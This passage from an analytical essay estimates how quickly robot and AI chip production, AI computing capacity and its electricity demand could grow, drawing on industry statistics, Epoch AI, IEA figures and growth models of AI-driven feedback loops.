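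The estimate also leaves out equipment. In the growth formula Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), doubling both the number of workers and what each can do has the same effect as quadrupling the number of workers. With the same equipment, output rises 2.5-fold rather than fourfold. Multiplying this by three for better organisation gives 7.6, while using Binder's one-sixth gain instead gives about 2.9. Night shifts could get more out of the same machines, so the formula may underestimate the gain at some factories. But it overestimates the gain at a power station that already runs at full capacity, because better organisation can't triple a turbine's output.

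A threefold gain looks easier to defend than a tenfold one. It would still be enormous by historical standards, although it would happen only once. It could also bring full automation sooner, because the people and factories that gained from it could build the first large batches of robots.

### Industrial robots in 2026

About 5 million industrial robots were working in factories at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate, the stock would double in about eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots during the year, adding about 13% to the stock, while retirements removed about 4%. The federation expects annual installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or only about 7% a year.

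Most of these robots are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a programmed movement, and people still do most factory work. The International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026) put the world average at 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees. South Korea, the leader, has one for about every nine.

Some industrial robots make other machines. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and that its metal and machinery industry took 78,700 of them, 44% more than the year before. That industry makes far more than robots, so this is only a loose indicator of machines building machines. At the Japanese manufacturer Yaskawa, robots assemble robots, much as Fujitsu Fanuc planned in 1981. The American companies Tesla and Figure AI plan to use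 robots on the lines that will make their humanoids, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. In all these cases, robots help with part of the work, and the plant still depends on suppliers with human staff. Closure, the share of a new machine's needs that existing machines supply, remains low.

### Humanoids: many more robots, little factory work

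Production of humanoid robots is growing much faster, from a much smaller base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that about 16,000 were made in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Another 16,000 shipped in the third quarter, bringing the total for the first nine months to 38,000.

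Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a Chinese industry report whose figure for the first six months is higher than Counterpoint's for the first nine. The two figures must cover different things, so the number shipped is uncertain by a factor of about two. Both sources show that China dominates. Fortune (2026) reports that the American companies Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while the Chinese firms AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000.

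How customers use the robots matters more for self-replication. More than 60% of the humanoids that Counterpoint Research counted in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and the production of training data. Logistics took 5% and manufacturing 13%, or about 2,900 humanoids, in a period when factories installed about 300,000 ordinary industrial robots. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), a news item on Counterpoint's latest figures, attributes most of the third-quarter growth to parks, shops and other public places rather than factories. Most buyers so far want robots to display or study, and that demand could run out long before production reaches the millions.

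Humanoid robot prices are already near the $30,000 that Binder assumed for mass production. Unitree's child-sized G1 costs about $13,500, and Tesla's reported target for the full-sized Optimus is $20,000, as Binder notes. According to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), AgiBot had nearly $300 million in revenue in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids. That is roughly $31,000 per robot, including any revenue from other products and services. Price therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle, at least for simple designs. But Binder also assumed that the robot could replace four full-time workers, and no humanoid on sale today can do that.

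Factory trials are the best evidence on what the robots can do, but the published results give little detail. AgiBot has groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car parts. Galbot, another Chinese firm, tested a heavy-duty robot with two arms and wheels on battery lines at CATL in March 2026. Counterpoint Research calls that test successful but doesn't give a success rate, a speed, or the number of times people had to step in. Without those numbers, we can't tell how much human labour the robots save. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time, so someone has to be there to step in on the other 63% of jobs.

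Orders suggest that some manufacturers are satisfied, or at least curious. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, raised its 2026 target for Walker S robots to 5,000, up from 2,000 to 3,000.

### How many humanoids could factories build by 2030?

Denain and Rivière asked how fast production could rise if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual work. In their scenario, this happens at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and funding does not limit production afterwards. Production in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of 64,000, so it would have to triple by the end of 2027, which is roughly the pace of the past year.

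One way to estimate how quickly production could speed up is to look at past industrial expansions. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber production went from almost no growth to 4.65-fold a year, but still took four years to become a large industry. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Applying that increase to humanoid robots gives production of 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

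Estimates based on what a manufacturer would have to build and buy gave lower numbers. A new factory takes six to nine months in China if everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries, though a Western firm could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require about 40,000 construction workers, and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000 people, which isn't many for an industry of that size.

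Parts are a tighter limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but a humanoid also needs high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the calculation uses six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 robots a year, if all the reducers went to them. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would lower that limit to about 170,000. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, because they need tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and no clean rooms. Chinese firms are already expanding production.

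Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable in this scenario, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. Market forecasts are far lower. IDC (2026), another research firm, expects shipments of just over 510,000 by 2030. IDC assumes gradual improvements in hardware and applications, whereas Denain and Rivière assume a sudden leap in ability, so the forecasts don't really conflict.

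The same numbers can be used to check Binder's transition model, in which the stock of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. If annual production rose linearly from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 7.5 million at the end of 2030, then stayed at that level for another year, the world would build about 20 million humanoids in those four years, which matches Binder's model. If production reached only 2.25 million a year by the end of 2030, the middle of the range that Denain and Rivière call clearly achievable, the four-year total would be about 6 million.

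Binder's path therefore depends on the more optimistic half of Denain and Rivière's estimate. But they assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots. They expect such robots to matter only after the first few waves of production, when enough capable ones are at work to help with the next factory.

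## Does more AI capacity lead to more AI hardware?

Humanoid robots are still a tiny business compared with the computers that run AI software. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, takes in about as much revenue from data-centre equipment every six hours as the robot maker AgiBot did in total in the first half of 2026. These computers also create a feedback loop, in which chips run AI services, the services earn money or attract investors, and the money buys more chips.

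Most of this loop is financial. AI earns money by answering customers' questions and writing their code, but people decide to spend that money on hardware, and an industry with human staff makes and installs it. A restaurant chain grows in the same way when it uses its profits to pay builders for new restaurants. The loop counts as self-replication only to the extent that AI and robots also design, make and install the chips.

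### Who pays for the chips?

Major technology companies spent about $447 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, according to Digitimes, an electronics news service. In March 2026, it reported a forecast of $650 billion for that year. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune. Some of this spending, such as on Amazon's warehouses, has little to do with AI.

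A large part of the money goes to Nvidia. In the quarter that ended in late October 2026, its data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier. It expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts the company's commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Such commitments support the loop because suppliers are reluctant to build factories without orders.

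Revenue from AI services covers only part of this spending. Outsiders can't calculate the exact share because the big cloud companies mostly don't report AI revenue separately. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualized revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, about 5% of the $447 billion the technology companies invested that year. Because the equipment lasts for several years, it is fairer to compare revenue with one year's depreciation. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $89 billion a year, and $20 billion would cover a little over a fifth of it, before electricity and salaries. Other companies sell AI services too, so the true share is higher.

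Much of what AI companies earn goes back into hardware. Most of their spending is on compute, which they mostly rent from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But the cloud companies have paid for the expansion largely out of older businesses such as advertising, online shopping and office software. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, a company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares. By late October, the expansion had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web.

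At the prices in Binder's calculations, rent alone could not finance the recent growth in AI computing capacity, so that growth depends on outside money. A $425,000 server rents for about $140,000 a year, or 33 cents per dollar of hardware. If the owner spent all the rent on new servers and had no electricity, staff or replacement costs, the stock would grow 1.4-fold in a year. If a dollar also bought 40% more computing power than it did when the owner bought the old servers, computing power would grow 1.6-fold. Actual capacity grew 2.6-fold in the past year. To finance that growth from rent alone, rents would have to be about twice as high, even with no running costs. An AI company that earns much more from a chip than it pays in rent could invest faster.

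### How fast is computing power growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which first appeared in its sales figures in the October quarter.

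Those figures measure new chips. For the installed stock, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought computing power equal to 20 million Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used for such comparisons. About 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Google, Meta and many other companies had the rest, so much of the world's AI hardware depends on businesses that would survive a fall in chatbot revenue.

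The 2.6-fold figure for growth in capacity comes from Epoch AI's *AI chips* and covers only calculations per second. An AI agent also needs fast memory and fast links between chips. On an index that accounts for these, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year.

Revenue from chip sales is a poor measure of how much hardware customers are getting. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so only about a quarter of what customers pay covers the cost of the goods. TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, attributes most of the growth in the chip market to rising prices and finds growth of only 11% in constant dollars. It also says sales of chip-making equipment are growing slowly. If that continues, there will be few new factories to make chips for the next round of AI spending.

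### From design to server

An AI chip starts as a design for billions of transistors. A chip factory, or fab, prints the design in layers onto a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print with it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory that AI chips use. A packaging plant then joins the processor and memory on a common base, and an assembly plant builds them into servers.

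| Step | What AI and robots do | What people do | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Suggest layouts; write and check code | Choose the architecture; approve the design | No new factory, but a new chip takes years |
| EUV machines | Help with engineering | Build, install and calibrate them | 12–18 months from order |
| Fabrication | Carry and process wafers; flag defects | Build the fab; repair equipment; trace faults | 2–4 years, then 1–2 years of tuning |
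| Memory | Much the same as in fabrication | Much the same as in fabrication | Years for a new fab, less to convert a line |
| Packaging | Place and bond the chips | Set up lines; deal with faults | Roughly 1–2 years |
| Server assembly | Mount parts on circuit boards; run tests | Fit boards, cables and cooling | Months |

The times for memory, packaging and assembly are rough estimates. The times for EUV machines and fabs come from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States. An EUV machine costs about $300 million, weighs 180 tons and takes four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine with installation. The essay gives ASML's output as 65 machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in another. Only the yearly figure is plausible, since ASML sold 44 in 2024.

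Fabs are already among the most automated factories in the world. According to the engineer, advanced fabs need people only to maintain and repair the equipment, and humanoid robots might raise output by less than 1%. Closure has to cover more than daily operation, because a fab that runs with almost no human labor may still be unable to make its own lithography machines or build another fab.

Much of the delay comes from raising yield, the share of chips that work. Making a chip takes thousands of steps, and a change in step 50 can cause a defect in step 350. Engineers have to run real wafers, look for defects, adjust the process and try again. One run can take months. AI can analyse the results faster, but it can't find a defect that the sensors didn't record, and some defects appear only at full production volume.

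Server assembly is further from full automation than chipmaking, but easier to expand. Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, said in 2025 that it planned to use humanoid robots at its Houston plant. If that works, robots would assemble AI servers there from chips made elsewhere.

### What has AI added to chip design?

Google's AlphaChip has the longest public record. It arranges the large blocks of a chip so that the wires between them are short. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those human experts spent months on. In a 2024 update, they compared its layouts with those of Google's engineers on three generations of the company's AI chips. AlphaChip's wires were on average 3.2% shorter in the first generation, 4.5% in the second and 6.2% in the third, and the number of blocks it arranged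 rose from 10 to 25.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaChip beats conventional layout software. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it on other designs. They found that a commercial layout tool and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that the test left out AlphaChip's training on earlier chips and used far less computing power. Both sides could be right, since a program can beat Google's engineers without beating the best conventional software. The comparison with conventional software matters more for the feedback loop, because designers would have used that software anyway.

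In 2022, Nvidia reported that its AI had designed a circuit for adding numbers that was 25% smaller than a leading commercial software tool's version and just as fast. Nvidia's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits designed this way, though they take up only a small part of the chip.

AI can also get more out of chips that already exist. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test programs, made one of the main calculations in training Gemini 23% faster. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also proposed removing unneeded bits from an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming Google chip, and engineers accepted the change after checking it.

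In these cases, AI did improve the hardware and software it runs on. But the improvements are small, and they are measured by the quality of a component, not by how much sooner a better chip reaches customers. A 25% smaller adder doesn't make a chip 25% cheaper, and finishing a layout in six hours saves little time if the first test wafers take months.

### Better chips and more chips

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes two hardware feedback loops. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and existing factories make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories, including the mines that supply them. Design tools such as AlphaChip contribute only to the chip-technology loop. A new chip design takes many months to reach production, while a new chip factory takes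 years to build. Forethought also expects AI to automate chip research well before chip production.

Recent growth in AI computing capacity has come from both more chips and more powerful chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. Most of the growth therefore came from the larger number of chips.

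However, AI companies can get more chips without more factories being built. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* points out that AI chips are valuable but take up a small part of the world's chip-making capacity. AI companies can therefore grow by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but only until they are using all of the capacity. Suppose that AI chips use 10% of the most advanced capacity, that each year's AI wafers deliver 40% more computing power than the previous year's, and that the capacity grows by 14% a year, the industry forecast that the Samsung engineer cites. For sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI companies would have to buy 79% more wafers every year. They would be using all of the capacity in about five years, or in less than three if they started at 30%. After that, sales of computing power could grow only 1.6-fold a year unless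 companies built factories faster.

Forethought estimates that better technology could raise chip performance about 100-fold within the current approach, and perhaps a million-fold before reaching physical limits. Making more chips could multiply total computing power by another 100,000 or so, using energy available on Earth. Forethought puts the chance that the chip-technology loop would speed up by itself at about 65%, and the chance that the chip-production loop would at about 80%. It calls these numbers very rough, and they exclude the effects of regulation and war.

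The higher figure for production follows from the same logic as Y = AK + BL with a rising A. But that logic applies to an industry that can build everything it uses, and chip making depends on more specialized suppliers than any other industry in the loop.

### Could chips hold back the whole economy?

In Binder's fastest-growing economy, data centres make up 0.5% of output. A reader suggested that chip production might be the main obstacle to doubling every year. Binder replied that semiconductors are too small a part of the physical capital to be the main obstacle, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. If fabs take a long time to build, the economy can start more of them earlier.

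That answer works for an economy that is already growing steadily. At Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, an economy becomes 5.9 times as large in three years. If a fab takes three years to build, almost five must be under construction for each one in operation. Even so, if working fabs were 0.5% of the economy's equipment, the unfinished ones would account for at most another 2.4%.

Critics object that this expansion can't start quickly, however much investors spend. A fab begun today produces nothing for two years or more, and ASML can't deliver ten times as many machines until its own suppliers have expanded. A shortage might also appear only after several doublings, once the economy had used up its spare capacity. Binder concedes that he hasn't investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector. This worry is fair because, in his data, chip factories have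 only the average amount of equipment for the electronics industry.

The Samsung engineer makes the most detailed case for slow growth. If AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and good humanoid robots were available, the engineer thinks advanced chip capacity would grow by 17–18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. The engineer describes this as a guess based on more than three years of working in fabs.

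The time horizon explains much of the disagreement. A fab takes two to four years to build, so hardly any that AI helped to start would be finished within two to three years. The forecast could be right about that period, and growth could still be several times faster in year five. These delays postpone the first extra chips, but they don't stop companies from building twenty fabs at once. ASML would have to produce many more machines to equip that many fabs. The engineer says a rise from 65 to over 200 machines a year within two years would change the conclusion.

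Suppose that an EUV lithography machine makes 100 exposures an hour and runs 80% of the time, that each wafer needs 20 exposures, and that each wafer yields 40 large working chips. One machine can then support 1.4 million chips a year, and the 65 that ASML makes in a year can support 91 million. That is more than four times all the AI computing power that customers had bought by the end of 2025, measured in H100s. AI companies would need every new machine, leaving none for the makers of phones, laptops and memory, and they would also need enough memory and packaging. Lithography therefore seems to have enough capacity for the first few doublings of AI hardware. After that, ASML and its suppliers would have to double their output as often as everyone else.

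Whether those doublings are necessary depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. With Binder's central figure, one eight-chip server can do the work of about 130 people. The 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025 could then replace 260 million workers, more than the American workforce of roughly 160 million, if the software were good enough. If a worker's job took 100 times as much computing power, which is within the range of Carlsmith's estimates, the same chips could replace only 2.6 million. Reaching 160 million would then take about four years at the current growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, or nearly nine at 1.6-fold. Binder accepts that very high compute requirements could slow growth considerably, but expects them to fall quickly as AI becomes more efficient.

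Older factories could partly ease this limit. Chips with larger features don't need EUV light, so many more factories could make them, but the same work would take more chips and more electricity. China is already attempting something like this, since export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of the country. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Money and policy also contribute to that gap, so the comparison shows only that large AI data centres are possible without EUV machines.

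### Why hardware research counts for so much

The 13% threshold for explosive growth comes from a 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek. In the model, software and hardware are separate sectors, each with its own research, and progress in either one makes AI more useful in both.

A simplified model shows why automating hardware research has a much larger effect than automating the production of final goods. Total AI work rises with better software, more computing power per dollar, and more spending on chips. Suppose that AI does a share f of the tasks in all research and production, the number of people stays constant, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. Doubling AI work then multiplies both research effort and output by 2^f.

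Next we need to know what the extra research produces. Forethought estimates that doubling research effort in software yields about 1.2 doublings of efficiency, and that doubling all the inputs to hardware research has historically yielded about 5 doublings of computing power per dollar. Doubling output doubles the money available for chips. One doubling of AI work therefore leads to

1.2f + 5f + f = 7.2f

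further doublings. With f at 10%, the first doubling causes 0.72 of another, which causes 0.52 of another, and the process dies out after about 3.6 doublings in all. With f at 20%, each round is 1.44 times as large as the one before, and growth accelerates. The dividing line is 1/7.2, or 14%.

The result is close to 13% partly by luck, because the full model includes other technology and uses its own estimates. But the sum still shows that better chips are the strongest loop, contributing 5 of the 7.2, compared with 1.2 for better software and 1 for more chips. Automating 20% of hardware research alone would be enough, as would automating 83% of software research alone.

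This makes the result very sensitive to the figure of 5. That figure comes from decades in which chip makers could keep shrinking transistors, and it covers all research inputs, including laboratories and test equipment. Forethought expects a lower number for research thinking alone, without the laboratories and equipment, and a still lower one as chips approach physical limits. The threshold would rise to 24% if the figure were 2, and to 45% if hardware research yielded nothing more. The essay *Considerations on transformative AI and explosive growth* describes the chip industry as about as mature as any in its scale and optimization, which is a reason to expect a figure below the historical one.

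The assumption of an elasticity of one matters just as much, and the Samsung engineer's account of yield suggests that one is too high. Suppose that developing a new manufacturing process takes three test runs of three months each, plus a year of analysis and planning. AI that did all the analysis and planning instantly would cut the total from 21 months to nine. That would automate more than half of the work, measured by time, and make development 2.3 times as fast. Doubling the number of AI researchers after that would save no more time, because the test runs would still take nine months.

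## How much electricity does a growing stock of AI machines need?

Every new server and robot draws power for as long as it runs. To find how much electricity a stock of machines uses in a year, multiply five numbers:

number of machines × power per machine × share of time running × overhead × 8,760 hours

Overhead is the power a site draws divided by the power that reaches its machines. In a data centre, the power that doesn't reach the machines is used for cooling or lost in converting the current. For a robot, it is lost in charging the battery.

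Binder assumes that an eight-chip server draws about 12 kilowatts and a robot draws 1 kilowatt. Suppose for now that the machines run constantly with no overhead.

| | A million servers | A billion robots |
|---|---|---|
| Power per machine | 12 kW | 1 kW |
| Total power | 12 GW | 1,000 GW |
| Electricity per year | 105 TWh | 8,760 TWh |
| Compared with world consumption in 2025 | 0.4% | 31% |

The last row uses the 28,600 terawatt-hours given in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics. Power plants generate somewhat more electricity than people consume because some is lost in power lines, so the shares of world generation are slightly smaller than the shares of consumption.

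Overhead and idle time change the server figure only moderately. Spencer and Singh's 2026 IEA report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, puts the overhead ratio at 1.1 to 1.2 in the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 in older ones. At a ratio of 1.2, a million servers need 126 terawatt-hours. If they also average only 70% of full power, because chips are often idle for lack of data or customers, they need 88 terawatt-hours.

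The robot figure leaves out the computing that controls the robots. With Carlsmith's central estimate for matching a human brain, a robot that works around the clock needs a thirtieth of a server, or 0.4 kilowatts. A billion robots would then need 33 million servers, and the total would rise to about 12,300 terawatt-hours, or 43% of world consumption. If matching a brain took 100 times as much computing, each robot would need 40 kilowatts for computing, and a billion of them would use 12 times as much electricity as the world does now.

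A billion such robots could do the work of about four billion people, which is more than the world's workforce. Under the central estimate, they would use about 3,100 kilowatt-hours a year for each worker replaced. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $310 a year, compared with $60,000 in wages at Binder's $30 an hour. The expense would be small for an owner, but supplying enough electricity for all the robots would be difficult.

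### Growth in work minus growth in efficiency

Let W be the work that the machines can do in a year and η the work they do per kilowatt-hour. Electricity use is W/η, so its growth rate is the growth rate of W minus the growth rate of η.

If capacity doubles every year (a rate of 0.69) and efficiency doubles every two years (0.35), electricity use grows at the difference between the two rates, 0.35, so it also doubles every two years. After ten years the machines do 1,024 times as much work with 32 times as much electricity.

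Servers' work is usually measured in calculations. Spencer and Singh find that leading AI chips' calculations per watt have risen 30–40% a year over the past decade, although the gains are slowing. Each machine still draws more power than before, because designers pack in more and faster chips. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

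The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. With a 35% gain in efficiency, that implies a 1.9-fold rise in electricity use. But the IEA estimates that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by only 50% in 2025. The gap may arise because the periods don't match exactly, new chips sit in warehouses and half-finished buildings for a while, and the IEA's category includes older sites that aren't expanding. The IEA's satellite tracking of the newest and largest sites is closer to the 1.9-fold figure. Their capacity more than tripled in 18 months, which is a little over twofold a year.

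Robots can't match the steady efficiency gains of chips, because a good electric motor already turns about 90% of its electricity into motion. Lighter limbs and better control could reduce a robot's electricity use further, but not halve it every two years. If each year the number of robots doubled and their efficiency improved by 3%, their total electricity use would still nearly double annually.

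### The energy it takes to make them

Embodied energy is the energy that goes into making a thing, including its materials. Suppose that making a machine takes as much energy as running it for b years. If the stock grows at rate g and a share d wears out each year, then

energy for making ÷ energy for running = b × (g + d)

For servers, b seems to be small. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Lovins (2025) puts the embodied energy of new AI equipment at perhaps an eighth of its direct electricity use. If that means an eighth of one year's use, it is about 13,000 kilowatt-hours for an eight-chip server. Chip factories use a lot of electricity, but they make a great many chips. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023, and that total included making chips for the world's phones and laptops. A quarter of a million eight-chip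 servers would use slightly more than that in a year.

We have to guess how much electricity it takes to build a humanoid robot. Smelting aluminium takes about 14 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. If a 70-kilogram robot, with its magnets, battery and chips, takes 30 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, building it uses 2,100 kilowatt-hours, or about as much as the robot uses in three months of running. At the 149 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of NASA's lunar factory, building it would use more than the robot uses in a year.

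A robot in a self-replicating industry also needs machine tools, factory frames and vehicles. This estimate assumes that these contain five tons of steel per robot. Making steel from ore takes roughly 4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram if electricity and hydrogen replace coal, so the steel adds 20,000 kilowatt-hours and raises b to 2.5 years. The table shows the energy used to make the machines as a percentage of the energy used to run them, if a tenth of the stock wears out each year.

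| Growth rate of the stock | Server (b = 0.125) | Robot alone (b = 0.24) | Robot and its steel (b = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 2% | 3% | 33% |
| 59% a year | 9% | 17% | 173% |
| 100% a year | 14% | 26% | 275% |

Five tons is an illustrative figure, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. In a mature industry, machines run for many years, so the energy used to make them is spread over those years. When a stock has just doubled, half of its machines are new, and the industry has already used all the energy needed to make them but has gotten little work from them.

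Manufacturing the machines would also account for a growing share of electricity demand as chips improve, because the efficiency of producing some materials rises much more slowly. The energy needed for a calculation falls by about a quarter each year, whereas aluminium smelters have cut their electricity use per kilogram only slightly in decades and can't go below about 6 kilowatt-hours.

Most steelmakers burn coal today, so much of this energy isn't electricity. If a fast-growing industry switched to electric processes, its electricity demand would grow faster than its energy use.

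### What data centres use now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. That is about 1.7% of world consumption. AI-focused data centres used about 150 terawatt-hours of it, a figure inferred from the IEA's projection that their use will roughly triple to 465 by 2030.

The IEA estimates these figures by counting the servers that manufacturers ship and calculating how much electricity they use. Company reports cover only part of the total. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used about 110 terawatt-hours in 2024.

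Epoch AI's count of chips, equal to 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, gives a rough check. If the stock grew 2.6-fold during the year, it would have averaged about 10 million. At 1.5 kilowatts each, an eighth of the power of Binder's server, these chips would have used about 135 terawatt-hours. The agreement between the two estimates is partly luck, because newer chips need less power for the same computing and this calculation leaves out cooling, but it makes a large error in either one less likely.

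Lovins gives a much lower figure for AI, 11% of data-centre power in 2025, although elsewhere in the paper he attributes about a quarter of data-centre use to AI. The IEA's figures imply about 30%. Part of the disagreement is over what to count, since ordinary servers also run some AI and AI-focused sites also do other work.

The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports that the United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of the world's data centre electricity use. According to the IEA, the United States used 45% of the total in 2024 (roughly 185 terawatt-hours) and China used 25% (roughly 105 terawatt-hours). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which estimates American use for the US government, put it at 176 terawatt-hours for 2023. Lovins puts data centres' share of American electricity at 4.4% in 2023 and 4.5% in 2024.

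The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts that total electricity demand will rise by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. A new data centre is therefore a bigger change for an American utility than for a Chinese one.

### Projections to 2030

In the IEA's central projection, data centres use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025. That would be around 3% of the 33,600 terawatt-hours of world demand in an IEA forecast reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. World demand would grow by about 1,100 terawatt-hours a year, and data centres would account for slightly less than a tenth of that increase.

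The projected tripling in five years means that AI's electricity use would grow about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. If the 50% rate continued, AI-focused data centres would use more than 1,100 terawatt-hours in 2030 rather than 465. The IEA expects a slowdown because chips, memory, power equipment and money are in short supply. For example, Spencer and Singh cite an analysts' estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year until 2027.

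Even so, the largest sites are growing very fast. 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese news article on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, says that fewer than 100 AI projects together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain at its peak. Running at that level all year, they would use 438 terawatt-hours, almost as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025. The article also says that data-centre capacity, measured by satellite, has grown tenfold in two years.

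Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 study projected that data centres in the United States would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. The range is wide because it covers different assumptions about how many AI servers manufacturers would ship and how heavily owners would use them. In 2025, the IEA projected that data centres' annual electricity use would grow between 2024 and 2030 by about 240 terawatt-hours in the United States and about 175 in China. The IEA expects the American increase to make up almost half of the country's growth in electricity demand, while Lovins thinks about a quarter is plausible.

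Other forecasts are higher. *Feeding the Machine*, a 2025 modelling study by Özgün, McConnell and colleagues from the Norwegian company DNV, collects forecasts that data centres will account for between 4.5% and more than 12% of electricity demand by 2030. Deloitte's figure of 1,065 terawatt-hours is close to the IEA's. Lovins cites a McKinsey scenario in which demand rises by 441% between 2023 and 2030. From his 2023 figure of 41 gigawatts, demand would reach about 1,900 terawatt-hours a year, twice the IEA's projection.

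Uncertainty increases after 2030, when the shortages should ease. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* puts the top of the IEA's 2025 range at about 4.4% of world electricity by 2035.

### The record of overestimates

People have predicted an electricity crisis from computers before. A *Forbes* article in 1999 suggested that the internet and personal computers would use nearly half of American electricity within a decade. Özgün and colleagues report that the actual share in the mid-2000s was a few per cent. Lovins blames such claims for hundreds of unneeded power plants and large losses to investors, and warns that this could happen again at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

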